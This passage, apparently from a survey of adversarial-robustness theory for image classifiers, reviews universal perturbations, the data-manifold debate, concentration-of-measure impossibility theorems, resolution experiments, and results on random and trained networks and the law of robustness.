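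*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations for why a single perturbation can change the labels of most images. In the first, the boundaries are flat and the shortest routes to them from all images lie in a subspace of m dimensions. Adding or subtracting a perturbation about √m times as long as a typical shortest route is then enough to change most labels. For a linear classifier, m is at most the number of classes minus one. For deep networks, m is usually larger than the number of classes, and the predicted perturbations are too long to explain the observed ones.

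In the second explanation, the boundaries around most images bow inwards along the same few directions. A step in one of these directions crosses the boundary early, like the sideways step inside the ball. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that such shared directions are enough to produce small universal perturbations, and reported that deep networks have them. This is compatible with the negative average curvature that Paiton and colleagues found, because a few inward-bowing directions barely affect an average over thousands. The dispute over formulas also affects the curvature measurements behind this explanation. More direct support comes from random vectors drawn from the shared subspace, which worked well as universal perturbations, as the theorem predicts.

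### On or off the data manifold

Natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. Many researchers picture this part as a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Researchers often claim that the decision boundary nearest to an image lies off this surface, where the network has seen no training data.

The dimpled-manifold account, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in 2021, is a detailed version of this claim. On their view, training first brings the boundary close to the whole manifold, then bends it gently to one side or the other around the training images. The shortest path across the boundary is then roughly perpendicular to the manifold. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries are also closest in directions in which the data hardly vary.

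Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested the claim on an artificial visual task for which they knew the true class borders. Restricting the adversarial examples to the manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors. The remaining errors were mostly near a true border and resembled ordinary mistakes on difficult images.

Part of that reduction would be expected even if the boundary were unrelated to the manifold. The formula of Fawzi and colleagues implies that restricting an attack to 30 random dimensions out of 3,072 makes the shortest perturbation about ten times longer. A low-dimensional manifold restricts the attack in much the same way, and many errors would therefore fall outside a fixed perturbation budget. For the same reason, even a randomly oriented boundary would usually be nearest in a direction that leaves the manifold.

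A second result is therefore stronger evidence that a lack of training data off the manifold contributes to the problem. When Kindermans and Staats trained the network on images with Gaussian noise, which spreads the training data into the space around the manifold, adversarial errors fell by a similar amount. But leaving the manifold is not enough to cause an error. Random noise also moves images in directions almost entirely off the manifold, and ordinary networks tolerate noise many times larger than an adversarial perturbation.

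Stutz, Hein and Schiele showed in 2019 that some adversarial examples lie on the manifold, using data whose manifold they knew or could approximate with an image generator. They argued that these examples are ordinary generalisation errors. They also found that standard attacks usually produce examples off the manifold. Their results do not rule out that the nearest adversarial examples are usually off the manifold.

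## Theorems that hold for every classifier

Attacks, certificates and measurements of the boundary concern particular networks, but some theorems give upper bounds on the distance to the boundary that hold for every classifier. They show that most inputs must lie within a certain distance of a misclassified input or one that the classifier labels differently. Each theorem assumes something about how the data are distributed, and natural images seem to violate that assumption.

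### Isoperimetry and concentration on a sphere

On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the coordinates of a random point are typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 for n = 500. If we call the first coordinate the height, then nearly all points are close to the equator, where the height is zero, when n is large. About 97% of the surface has a height between −0.1 and 0.1 in 500 dimensions, compared with 10% in three dimensions. The same is true of every other equator, because the choice of the first coordinate was arbitrary.

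The isoperimetric inequality extends this to sets of any shape. Expanding a set by ε means adding every point within a distance ε of it. Among all sets that cover a given share of the sphere, a cap, which is the part on one side of a flat cut, grows the least when expanded. Half a sphere is a cap with an equator as its edge, so a small expansion takes in nearly all the remaining points. Any other set that covers half the sphere grows at least as much, however its pieces are arranged. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, use the following bound, with distances measured along the surface:

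share covered ≥ 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

For ε = 0.1, this fraction is at least 94.8% in 500 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, at most about one part in 7 million is left out. This is an example of concentration of measure, the tendency in many high-dimensional spaces for almost all points to lie close to any set that is not very small.

### The concentric-spheres theorem

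Gilmer and colleagues applied isoperimetry to an artificial task. The inputs lie on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. If it mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. A cap is the arrangement of errors that keeps them farthest from the other points. With μ = 1% and n = 500, the edge of the cap is at a height of 2.33/22.4, or 0.10. Most points are near the equator, so their average distance to the cap is also about 0.10. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. The theorem itself leaves a constant factor open, but Gilmer and colleagues checked the formula by measuring the distances from a million random points to actual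 caps.

Lowering the error rate raises this bound only slowly. Doubling it from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

In their main experiment, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million new points. They then searched for errors from random points on the inner sphere, using a version of projected gradient descent that returns to the sphere after every step. The nearest errors they found were 0.18 from the starting points on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. If the network's error rate was one in 10 million, the formula gives a maximum average distance of 0.23, which is consistent with this result. The true average may be below 0.18, because the search may have missed closer errors.

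These errors lie exactly on the data manifold, so a lack of training data away from the manifold cannot explain them. The design of the network also seems to matter little. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and compared error rates with distances at several stages of training. All the measured distances were close to the theoretical maximum, so no other classifier with the same error rate could have had errors much farther from typical points. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors in the fully trained networks.

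### Perfect classifiers for the same data

The theorem allows a classifier to make no errors. Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that a classifier that checks whether a point's distance from the centre exceeds 1.15 makes no errors on this task and withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.15. No classifier can do better on both spheres, because they are only 0.3 apart. This 0.15 is smaller than the 0.18 measured for the ReLU network, but it is the distance to a label change in the space between the spheres, where no data lie, whereas 0.18 is the distance to errors on the inner sphere itself.

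One of the networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained did learn the task perfectly. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, and the network makes no errors if every axis of the ellipsoid has a half-length between 1 and 1.3. After the network was trained on 50 million points, all 500 axes met this condition.

When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same design on only a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its axes had the wrong length. For a typical input, the errors from axes that are too long and too short cancel out, so the label is right. But an attacker can choose an input that lies mostly along axes whose errors don't cancel. In another run, the network started out perfect but became vulnerable within 1,000 training steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose, because the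 training loss rewards confidence on typical points and does not directly penalise rare errors.

A different method achieves nearly perfect results with much less data. In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) link every pair of points less than about 1.49 apart. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. The inner points therefore form one connected group, and the outer points stay isolated. They proved that perturbations of up to 0.0375 leave this pattern unchanged, except for a share of points that shrinks exponentially with the dimension. They also observe that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, fails on this task because points on the outer sphere are generally closer to the inner sphere's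 points than to one another.

### A theorem that includes perfect classifiers

Shafahi and colleagues proved a result that does not depend on an error rate. It counts any small change that gives a member of class c a different label, so it applies to perfect classifiers too. The inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere, which is true of every label except possibly one. The proof has four steps:

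1. The points with other labels cover at least half the sphere.
2. By the isoperimetric inequality, all but a share δ = √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere is within ε of these points.
3. A member of class c is safe if the classifier labels it correctly and every point within ε has the same label. All the safe members must therefore lie in the remaining share δ.
4. Suppose that the class is nowhere more than V times as dense as it would be if it were spread evenly over the whole sphere. The probability that a random member is safe is then at most Vδ.

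With probability at least 1 − Vδ, a random member of the class is therefore either misclassified or within ε of a point that the classifier labels differently.

The first three steps use only geometry, and the data affect the result only through V. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, δ is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. If the class is spread evenly over half the sphere, V is 2 and fewer than one member in 3 million is safe. If V is 7.4 million or more, Vδ is at least 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

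In this many dimensions, a cap that stops just over 5 degrees short of the equator covers only about a seven-millionth of the sphere, so a class spread evenly over it has a density V of about 7 million. High dimension makes δ tiny, but it also makes V enormous for any class with even a narrow gap between it and the boundary.

### From spheres to images

Images fill a cube rather than a sphere, because each of their n values is between 0 and 1. For the ℓ2 norm, Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar theorem on the cube, again for any label that covers at most half of it. A random member of the class is mislabelled or has an adversarial example within ε with a probability of at least

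1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, equal to 1 for a class spread evenly over the cube. The original statement has −2πε² in the exponent, which would make the guarantee stronger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it, since the proof only supports −πε².

The formula does not contain n, although the cube's diagonal grows as √n and is about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. If U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is mislabelled or within distance 1 of a point with another label, which is small compared with the diagonal. But a class with U = 1 is pure noise, with every pixel value independent of the others. At ε = 1, the theorem guarantees nothing once U reaches about 145. A class of 3,072-value images spread evenly over a slightly smaller cube, with sides only 0.2% shorter, has a U of about 470.

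The theorem also guarantees nothing at usual ℓ∞ budgets such as 8/255, even for pure noise, and Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not strengthen the guarantee much. For example, a classifier that checks only whether one particular value is above 0.5 splits the cube in half, but a change of 8/255 can alter its label on only about 6% of the cube. The guarantee is stronger for sparse changes. If the class is pure noise with 3,072 values, changing at most 200 of them can cause an error on all but about four images in a million.

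*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) instead assumes that a smooth generator turns random Gaussian vectors into images. Gaussian vectors have an isoperimetric inequality too, with half-spaces as the sets that grow the least. If two labels are equally common among the generated images, at least 99.7% of the Gaussian vectors are within a distance of 3 of a vector whose image has the other label. If the generator has a Lipschitz constant L, the two images are at most 3L apart. Gaussian vectors of 100 values have a typical length of 10, so a distance of 3 is fairly short.

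The strength of this result depends on L. Suppose two true classes are equally common and every image in one is at least D from every image in the other. Applying the argument to a perfect classifier shows that 3L must be at least D, so the generator can be very smooth (small L) only if some images of the two classes are close together.

### Any concentrated space

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, showed that the argument does not depend on a particular shape, such as a sphere or a cube. They use the concentration function α(b), which is the largest probability that can lie more than b away from a set with probability at least one half. They proved that if a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b), more than half of all inputs are within b of an error.

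Suppose, for contradiction, that at least half of the inputs are farther than b from every error. Expanding this set by b covers all but α(b) of the space. The errors have a higher probability than α(b), so the expanded set contains at least one of them. That error is within b of an input in the original set, which contradicts the assumption. More than half of the inputs are therefore within b of an error, and expanding that set by b₂ covers all but α(b₂) of the space.

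On the sphere in 500 dimensions, the inequality that Shafahi and colleagues use bounds α(0.13) at just under 1%. If a classifier gets 1% of points wrong, more than half of all points are therefore within 0.13 of an error. Gilmer and colleagues obtained a smaller distance, about 0.10, because they used the exact shape of the worst error set. The result of Mahloujifar and colleagues is looser but covers many more spaces. For example, if an input consists of n independent parts, changing a number of parts proportional to √n is enough to turn most inputs into errors.

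The theorem applies only when the error rate exceeds α(b), so at small b it doesn't cover a classifier whose errors are extremely rare, and it doesn't cover a perfect classifier at any b. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore describe this line of work too broadly when they say it requires only a non-empty error region.

### Localized data

All these results assume that the data are spread out in some way. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They proved that at least one class must be localized, which means that nearly all its members lie in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with n. (Their own word is "concentrated", but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localized" because concentration of measure is almost the opposite property.)

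An input that withstands every ℓ2 perturbation up to ε must lie at least ε inside the region with its label. Removing a layer of thickness ε from a region of any shape inside an n-dimensional ball of radius 1 leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball's volume. For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, that is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Pal and colleagues point out that people recognise photographs fairly robustly, which suggests that natural images are localized in this sense.

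Robustness requires more than localization, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore also required the regions of different classes to be at least 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. A robust classifier then exists, since it can give each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region. The theorem does not show how to find such a classifier or whether ordinary training would find one.

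They illustrate this on the sphere that Shafahi and colleagues used. The members of one class surround a fixed point P, at distances spread uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of the first class is infinite at P, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees nothing about that class. A flat boundary at distance 0.1 from P separates the classes perfectly. With perturbations of up to 0.01, an attacker can change the label of only 10% of the first class and almost none of the second, however many dimensions the sphere has.

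The theorems do not contradict each other. Shafahi and colleagues noted that extreme densities could escape their bounds, and they expected real images to have such densities because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Whether the theorems apply to real images therefore has to be tested empirically.

### Estimates from real datasets

Gilmer and colleagues investigated how strong a theorem like theirs could be for MNIST. They looked for a hypothetical error set that contains 1% of the digits but lies as far as possible from the rest, and chose a half-space along the direction in which the images vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to this set is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3.

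A theorem based only on the error rate must also hold for the half-space, so for a 1% error rate it cannot give an upper bound below 6.59. It therefore can't explain why the ordinary network's errors are as close as 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but an average distance of about 5.0. Both distances are upper bounds found by attacks. If the ordinary network's true distance is shorter, the gap that the theorem leaves unexplained is even larger.

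Later work made this kind of search more systematic. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated the concentration of image data from samples by searching a chosen collection of sets for those that grow the least. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among half-spaces in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. A dataset's concentration limits how robust any classifier with a given error rate can be. Each slow-growing set found shows that this limit is at least as high as the robustness that set allows, apart from sampling error. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility theorems should not discourage the search for more robust ones.

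Shafahi and colleagues also questioned whether high dimension causes adversarial vulnerability. They replaced each MNIST pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels and proved that this multiplies the best achievable ℓ2 distance by exactly b. The perturbation per pixel stays the same, so the extra dimensions don't make robustness inherently harder to achieve. Tanay and Griffin had found nearly the same scaling for linear classifiers on enlarged digits. Deep networks with ordinary training nevertheless became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the training. After adversarial training, the distances doubled each time the image's width doubled, consistent with the theorem.

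Shafahi and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136 dimensions, with classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that the complexity of the images affects vulnerability more than their size does.

### Resolution and vulnerability in 192 networks

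Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published the most detailed test of these ideas in June 2026. They used three collections of high-resolution pictures: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and the output of ten image generators, where the task is to identify the generator. They reduced every picture to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, which varied the number of values per picture from 12,288 to 480,000 while keeping the content the same. At each size they trained each of four network designs in four ways, using ordinary training, adversarial training and two kinds of image clean-up (JPEG compression and denoising), for a total of 192 networks, 64 per collection.

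They first checked whether the image classes are localized. For each class they measured the volume of a box that contains all its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary. This calculation needs more images than dimensions, so they used images only 32 to 96 pixels wide and generated at least 30,000 altered copies per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and the like. As the width rose from 32 to 96 pixels, the side of a cube with the same volume as an average class's box fell from 0.45 to 0.05 for the seeds, from 0.44 to 0.10 for food, and from 0.28 to 0.07 for the generated images.

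These volumes make the cube theorem useless for such images. For the seeds at a width of 32 pixels, it guarantees adversarial examples only if the root-mean-square change per value is at least about half the range from black to white. At 96 pixels, the change must be nearly the whole range. The boxes may be too small, since the copies of seed images came from only 300 originals per class, but their exact size does not affect the conclusion. In the attacks on the 192 networks, a root-mean-square change of 0.026 was enough to fool even the most robust model on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The theorem could explain this only if the side of the equivalent cube were above 0.99.

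Localization makes a robust classifier possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the classes might still be too close together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues considered it infeasible to check the separation of whole classes, though other researchers have measured the gaps between sampled images. Their study instead attacked the networks using projected gradient descent with a very large budget, stopping as soon as the label changed. It recorded the mean squared change per value that was enough to change the label of 90% of the correctly labelled images.

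This per-value distortion fell as resolution rose in all three collections and under all four kinds of training. For the most robust model at each size, it fell about sixfold on food images and more than twentyfold on generated images as image width increased from 64 to 400 pixels. The theorems' central assumption fails for these images, but the vulnerability that the theorems were meant to explain still grows with dimension, at least by this measure.

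Boundary distance in the ℓ2 norm is a different measure. It is the square root of the number of values times the mean squared change. From 64 to 400 pixels, the number of values grows by a factor of 39, so the ℓ2 length falls only if the mean squared change falls by more than that. Converting some of the published figures gives:

| Images and model | Fall in mean squared change | ℓ2 length at 64 pixels | ℓ2 length at 400 pixels |
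|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds, CLIP, no defence | 10-fold | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Seeds, most robust model at each size | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food, MobileNet, no defence | 28-fold | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Food, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Generated images, ResNet-50, no defence | 132-fold | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Generated images, MobileNet, adversarial training | 342-fold | 0.93 | 0.32 |

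At high resolution, the ℓ2 length rose for all 16 combinations of design and training on the food images. On the generated images, it fell for seven of the 16, all MobileNet or ResNet-50 models. In most cases, the nearest error the attack found was farther away, but the change was spread over so many more pixels that each pixel changed less. All these lengths are upper bounds, and part of the rise could be because the attack works less well on larger images.

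The rows for CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder, are harder to interpret because they combine the effect of resolution with the effect of resizing. The model resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels before processing it, enlarging the smallest and shrinking the largest.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. They proved that the extra distortion this requires becomes negligible in high dimensions if every label covers at least a fixed share of the cube. The proof also requires a bounded class density, so it has the same gap as the untargeted theorem. In the experiments, targeted perturbations were about 1.5 to 2 times as long in ℓ2 as untargeted ones. This ratio shrank as resolution increased for seeds and food, but not consistently for generated images.

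These results leave open whether the mean squared change needed to fool a network falls with picture size because of high-dimensional geometry, the images or the networks. Shafahi and colleagues' proof for enlarged digits suggests that the networks are at least partly responsible. A classifier for pictures 256 pixels wide could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to a classifier for pictures 64 pixels wide. Averaging shortens any perturbation at least fourfold in ℓ2, so the combined classifier would withstand perturbations four times as long as the smaller one does, and the mean squared change needed to fool it would not fall.

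For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on food, that would turn a length of 2.0 at 64 pixels into 7.9 at 256, whereas the network trained directly on the larger pictures had a length of only 4.1. The comparison is approximate because the researchers shrank their pictures by interpolation instead of block averaging. The combined classifier would also be no more accurate than the low-resolution one. Still, the comparison shows that higher resolution does not by itself make the distortion per pixel fall.

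## Theorems about random and trained networks

Theorems that hold for every classifier depend on assumptions about the data. Other theorems make assumptions about the network instead. Some concern networks with random weights, while others concern the effect of training or the number of parameters. Theorems of this second kind can apply even when a robust classifier exists for the same data.

### Networks with random weights

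Training usually starts from random weights. Suppose a network with random weights has d input values and a single output whose sign gives the label. Its labels mean nothing, so an adversarial example is just a nearby input with a different prediction. For many such networks and any fixed input x, most choices of weights give an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of C‖x‖/√d, where the constant C does not depend on d. For a CIFAR-10 image, ‖x‖/√d is 1.8% of the image's ℓ2 norm.

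The simplest case is a random linear classifier with the score w·x. The distance from x to its boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, the length of x's component along w. If w points in a random direction, this length is typically about ‖x‖/√d, and is less than a tenth of that for only about 8% of directions. A theorem that covers such classifiers therefore can't guarantee adversarial examples at a distance of smaller order than ‖x‖/√d.

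A nonlinear network's slope can change between an input and the decision boundary. The proofs show that it barely changes when the weights are random, which confirms the linearity argument of Goodfellow and colleagues for these networks.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind for the ℓ2 norm, up to a logarithmic factor in the distance. An earlier theorem by Shamir and others showed that changing a few input values is enough to change the classification, but it did not limit the size of each change. Daniely and Schacham's proof required each layer to be much narrower than the one before.

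Later work relaxed this condition. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) allowed more neurons than input values, though not exponentially many. For ReLU networks, the step can follow a direction that does not depend on x, which makes it a universal perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to deeper networks. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed almost any common activation function. Its proof requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient.

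All these proofs concern fully connected networks, but most image classifiers have used convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional ReLU networks of any width, using concentration of measure on the space of rotations. Its perturbation is longer than ‖x‖/√d, and its proof does not show how to find it. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the length to the order of ‖x‖/√d and proved that a single gradient step is enough to find the perturbation.

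For an input with every value between −1 and 1, Daniely and Mehalel show that three things are very likely:

1. The output is small, with an absolute value of at most a constant a.
2. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is large, with a length of at least a constant C.
3. The gradient changes little nearby. Within a distance of 2a/C from the input, it changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign. With a = 2 and C = 1, for example, a path of length 4 changes the output by at least 2.67. The constants do not grow with the number of input values. An input with 3,072 values of typical size 1 has a length of 55, and one with 100 times as many values has a length of 554, but a path of length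 4 is enough for both. The proof that one straight step also works is slightly longer.

The output is small because it is a sum of many terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. To bound how much the gradient changes, Daniely and Mehalel had to show that no convolutional layer stretches any input by more than a constant factor. They used a Fourier decomposition to split the input into small parts that the layer processes separately, then bounded how much the layer stretches each part.

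Daniely and Mehalel's theorem requires a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently large input image. The number of channels (values computed at each position) must not grow too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLUs but allows smooth approximations of them. They conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLUs.

Any theorem guaranteeing that random ReLU networks have adversarial examples must limit their depth. Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network can compute almost the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples. Even when the depth stays fixed as d grows, the constant in their bound on the distance is exponential in the number of layers.

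None of these theorems covers trained weights, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether networks stay nearly linear during training. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment on networks of two to eight layers trained to separate even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images so that ‖x‖/√d was 1, and for most of 1,000 images they found an adversarial example within a few units. These distances are of the predicted order, but that doesn't show they have the same cause as in random networks.

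### How training can lead to a nearby boundary

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can produce a decision boundary close to the data even when a robust network fits the same data. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

Many different networks can fit the same training data, and the training method favours some of them, a tendency known as implicit bias. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had already described this bias for two standard losses. Once the network labels every training example correctly, its weights keep growing and their direction approaches a candidate solution to the following problem: find the smallest weights for which every training example has an output of the right sign and a size of at least 1. (A candidate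 solution satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum but need not be the best one.)

For a linear classifier without a constant term, smaller weights with the same outputs mean longer distances, because the distance is the output divided by the length of w. Vardi and colleagues give an example where the opposite happens in a two-layer network. There are d training examples, each with one coordinate equal to √d and the rest zero, and half of them belong to each class. Two networks each have one neuron per example:

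- In the first network, each neuron multiplies its own coordinate by 2/√d and subtracts 1.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies its own coordinate by 1/√d and subtracts nothing.

Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 on every training example. In the first, all the other neurons are well below the point where they switch on, so changing the label takes a perturbation of length at least √d/2, which is 27.7 for d = 3,072. The second network has smaller weights, but every other neuron is exactly at its switching point. An attacker can raise all d/2 coordinates of the opposite class by 2/√d each, which switches on d/2 neurons at once and brings the output to zero. This perturbation has length √2, or about 1.41, for any d.

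The general theorem applies to training inputs of length √d that are nearly orthogonal. This limits the number of examples, m, to about d/3 if the inputs are exactly orthogonal, and to roughly √d if they point in random directions. If neither class is rare, a perturbation of order √(d/m) reverses the label of every training example. For random directions and m close to its limit, the perturbation's size is about d^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. Reversing the labels of a robust network with one neuron per example would require perturbations of order √d.

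The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of the positive examples minus the sum of the negative ones. It therefore works on every training example, with its sign reversed for one class, and on every network that gradient flow could reach from any starting point. This reproduces universal perturbations and transfer between models in a simple setting. Making the network wider does not help. In experiments with 100 to 1,000 input values, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness with many more examples than the theorem allows, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

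*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to test examples and much larger training sets. The data form k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to each other, and every example in a cluster has the same label. With at least k(ln d)² training examples (about 64 per cluster for d = 3,072), the trained network labels almost all new examples correctly. However, if each class has a sizeable fraction of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes nearly all of these labels. A network with one neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands perturbations of up to √d/8.

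The robust network is sensitive only to the direction of the input's own cluster, whereas the trained one is sensitive to all k cluster directions, so an attacker can combine many small changes. A nearest-neighbour classifier would also be robust on these data if the clusters were tight.

These theorems prove that training alone can cause a network with low test error to have a decision boundary close to the data, but their assumptions differ greatly from practice. The networks have only two layers, and even a linear classifier can separate the clusters. Unprocessed photographs are also far from orthogonal to one another, since none of their pixel values are negative.

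### Results pointing the other way

A different activation function can reverse the outcome. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) studied similar data, with K cluster centres of length 1 at right angles to each other, and compared two classifiers that they expected training to produce. With ordinary ReLUs, the neurons' weights point towards the average of each class, and a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√K changes most labels. With a "polynomial ReLU", which responds much less to inputs that are poorly aligned with a neuron's weights, the weights point towards individual clusters. This classifier withstands perturbations of almost √2/2, half the distance between two centres. For 100 clusters, the two perturbation sizes are 0.10 and 0.71.

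The claim that gradient flow finds these two classifiers was at first only a conjecture. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proved the ReLU case in a slightly different setting with a fixed second layer. Min and Vidal (2025) proved in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* that, with the polynomial activation, gradient flow finds an optimally robust classifier without training on adversarial examples. Whether gradient methods are biased towards nearby boundaries therefore depends on the activation function and the data.

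Training can also approach a distant boundary extremely slowly. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with two ReLU neurons, one input value and two training examples, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but for almost every starting point the boundary's distance from 0 after t steps shrinks only as 1/ln t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million and then to a trillion.

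Smorodinsky and colleagues proved the rate only for this tiny network, but they consider it highly unlikely that larger networks would converge faster. Slow convergence also matters for the negative results, because those results also describe the limit of infinite training. Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate in their experiments to get close to that limit.

### The universal law of robustness

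Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. They proved that any model with p parameters that fits N noisy examples with d input values has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of order at least

√(Nd/p)

apart from logarithmic factors. The result covers neural networks of any depth, however they were trained, as long as the parameters are not extremely large.

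The law applies only if the inputs come from a distribution with strong concentration of measure, or a mixture of such distributions. The labels must also be partly random, and the model must fit them more closely than the true rule would, which means memorising some of the noise. Without noise, a very simple model might be enough. For example, a classifier with one parameter can solve the concentric-spheres task perfectly by comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise.

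The proof begins with a single function f with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of 1 and −1. Concentration of measure makes f nearly constant on almost all inputs, so it can't often be near both 1 and −1. For at least one label, f matches it on a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The probability that f fits all N examples is then at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about Nd/L², which gives the law.

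A model with one parameter per example (p = N) can typically fit the labels, but the law then requires a Lipschitz constant of order √d. MNIST has N = 60,000 training images with d = 784. If its images met the assumptions, a model with 60,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of about 28, ignoring constant factors. With 600,000 parameters it would be about 9, and reducing it to 1 would take Nd parameters, or about 47 million.

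This trade-off is nearly the best possible. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function with about Nd parameters by placing a small bump of the right sign around each training point. To use fewer parameters, they first project the inputs onto fewer dimensions. This brings the points closer together, so the bumps must be steeper.

For inputs with a weaker form of concentration, Bubeck and Sellke could prove only a bound of order N√d/p, which matches their main bound at p = N but falls faster as p grows. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to inputs without this kind of concentration.

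The law describes how the Lipschitz constant scales, but the proven constants are too small to be useful at the size of MNIST. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) derives an explicit version with a factor of 1/512 in front of the square root. Even under favourable assumptions, this factor reduces the bound of 28 to about 0.05. That is weaker than the trivial bound of 1, which holds for any function that outputs 1 and −1 at two points on the unit sphere, because the points are at most 2 apart.

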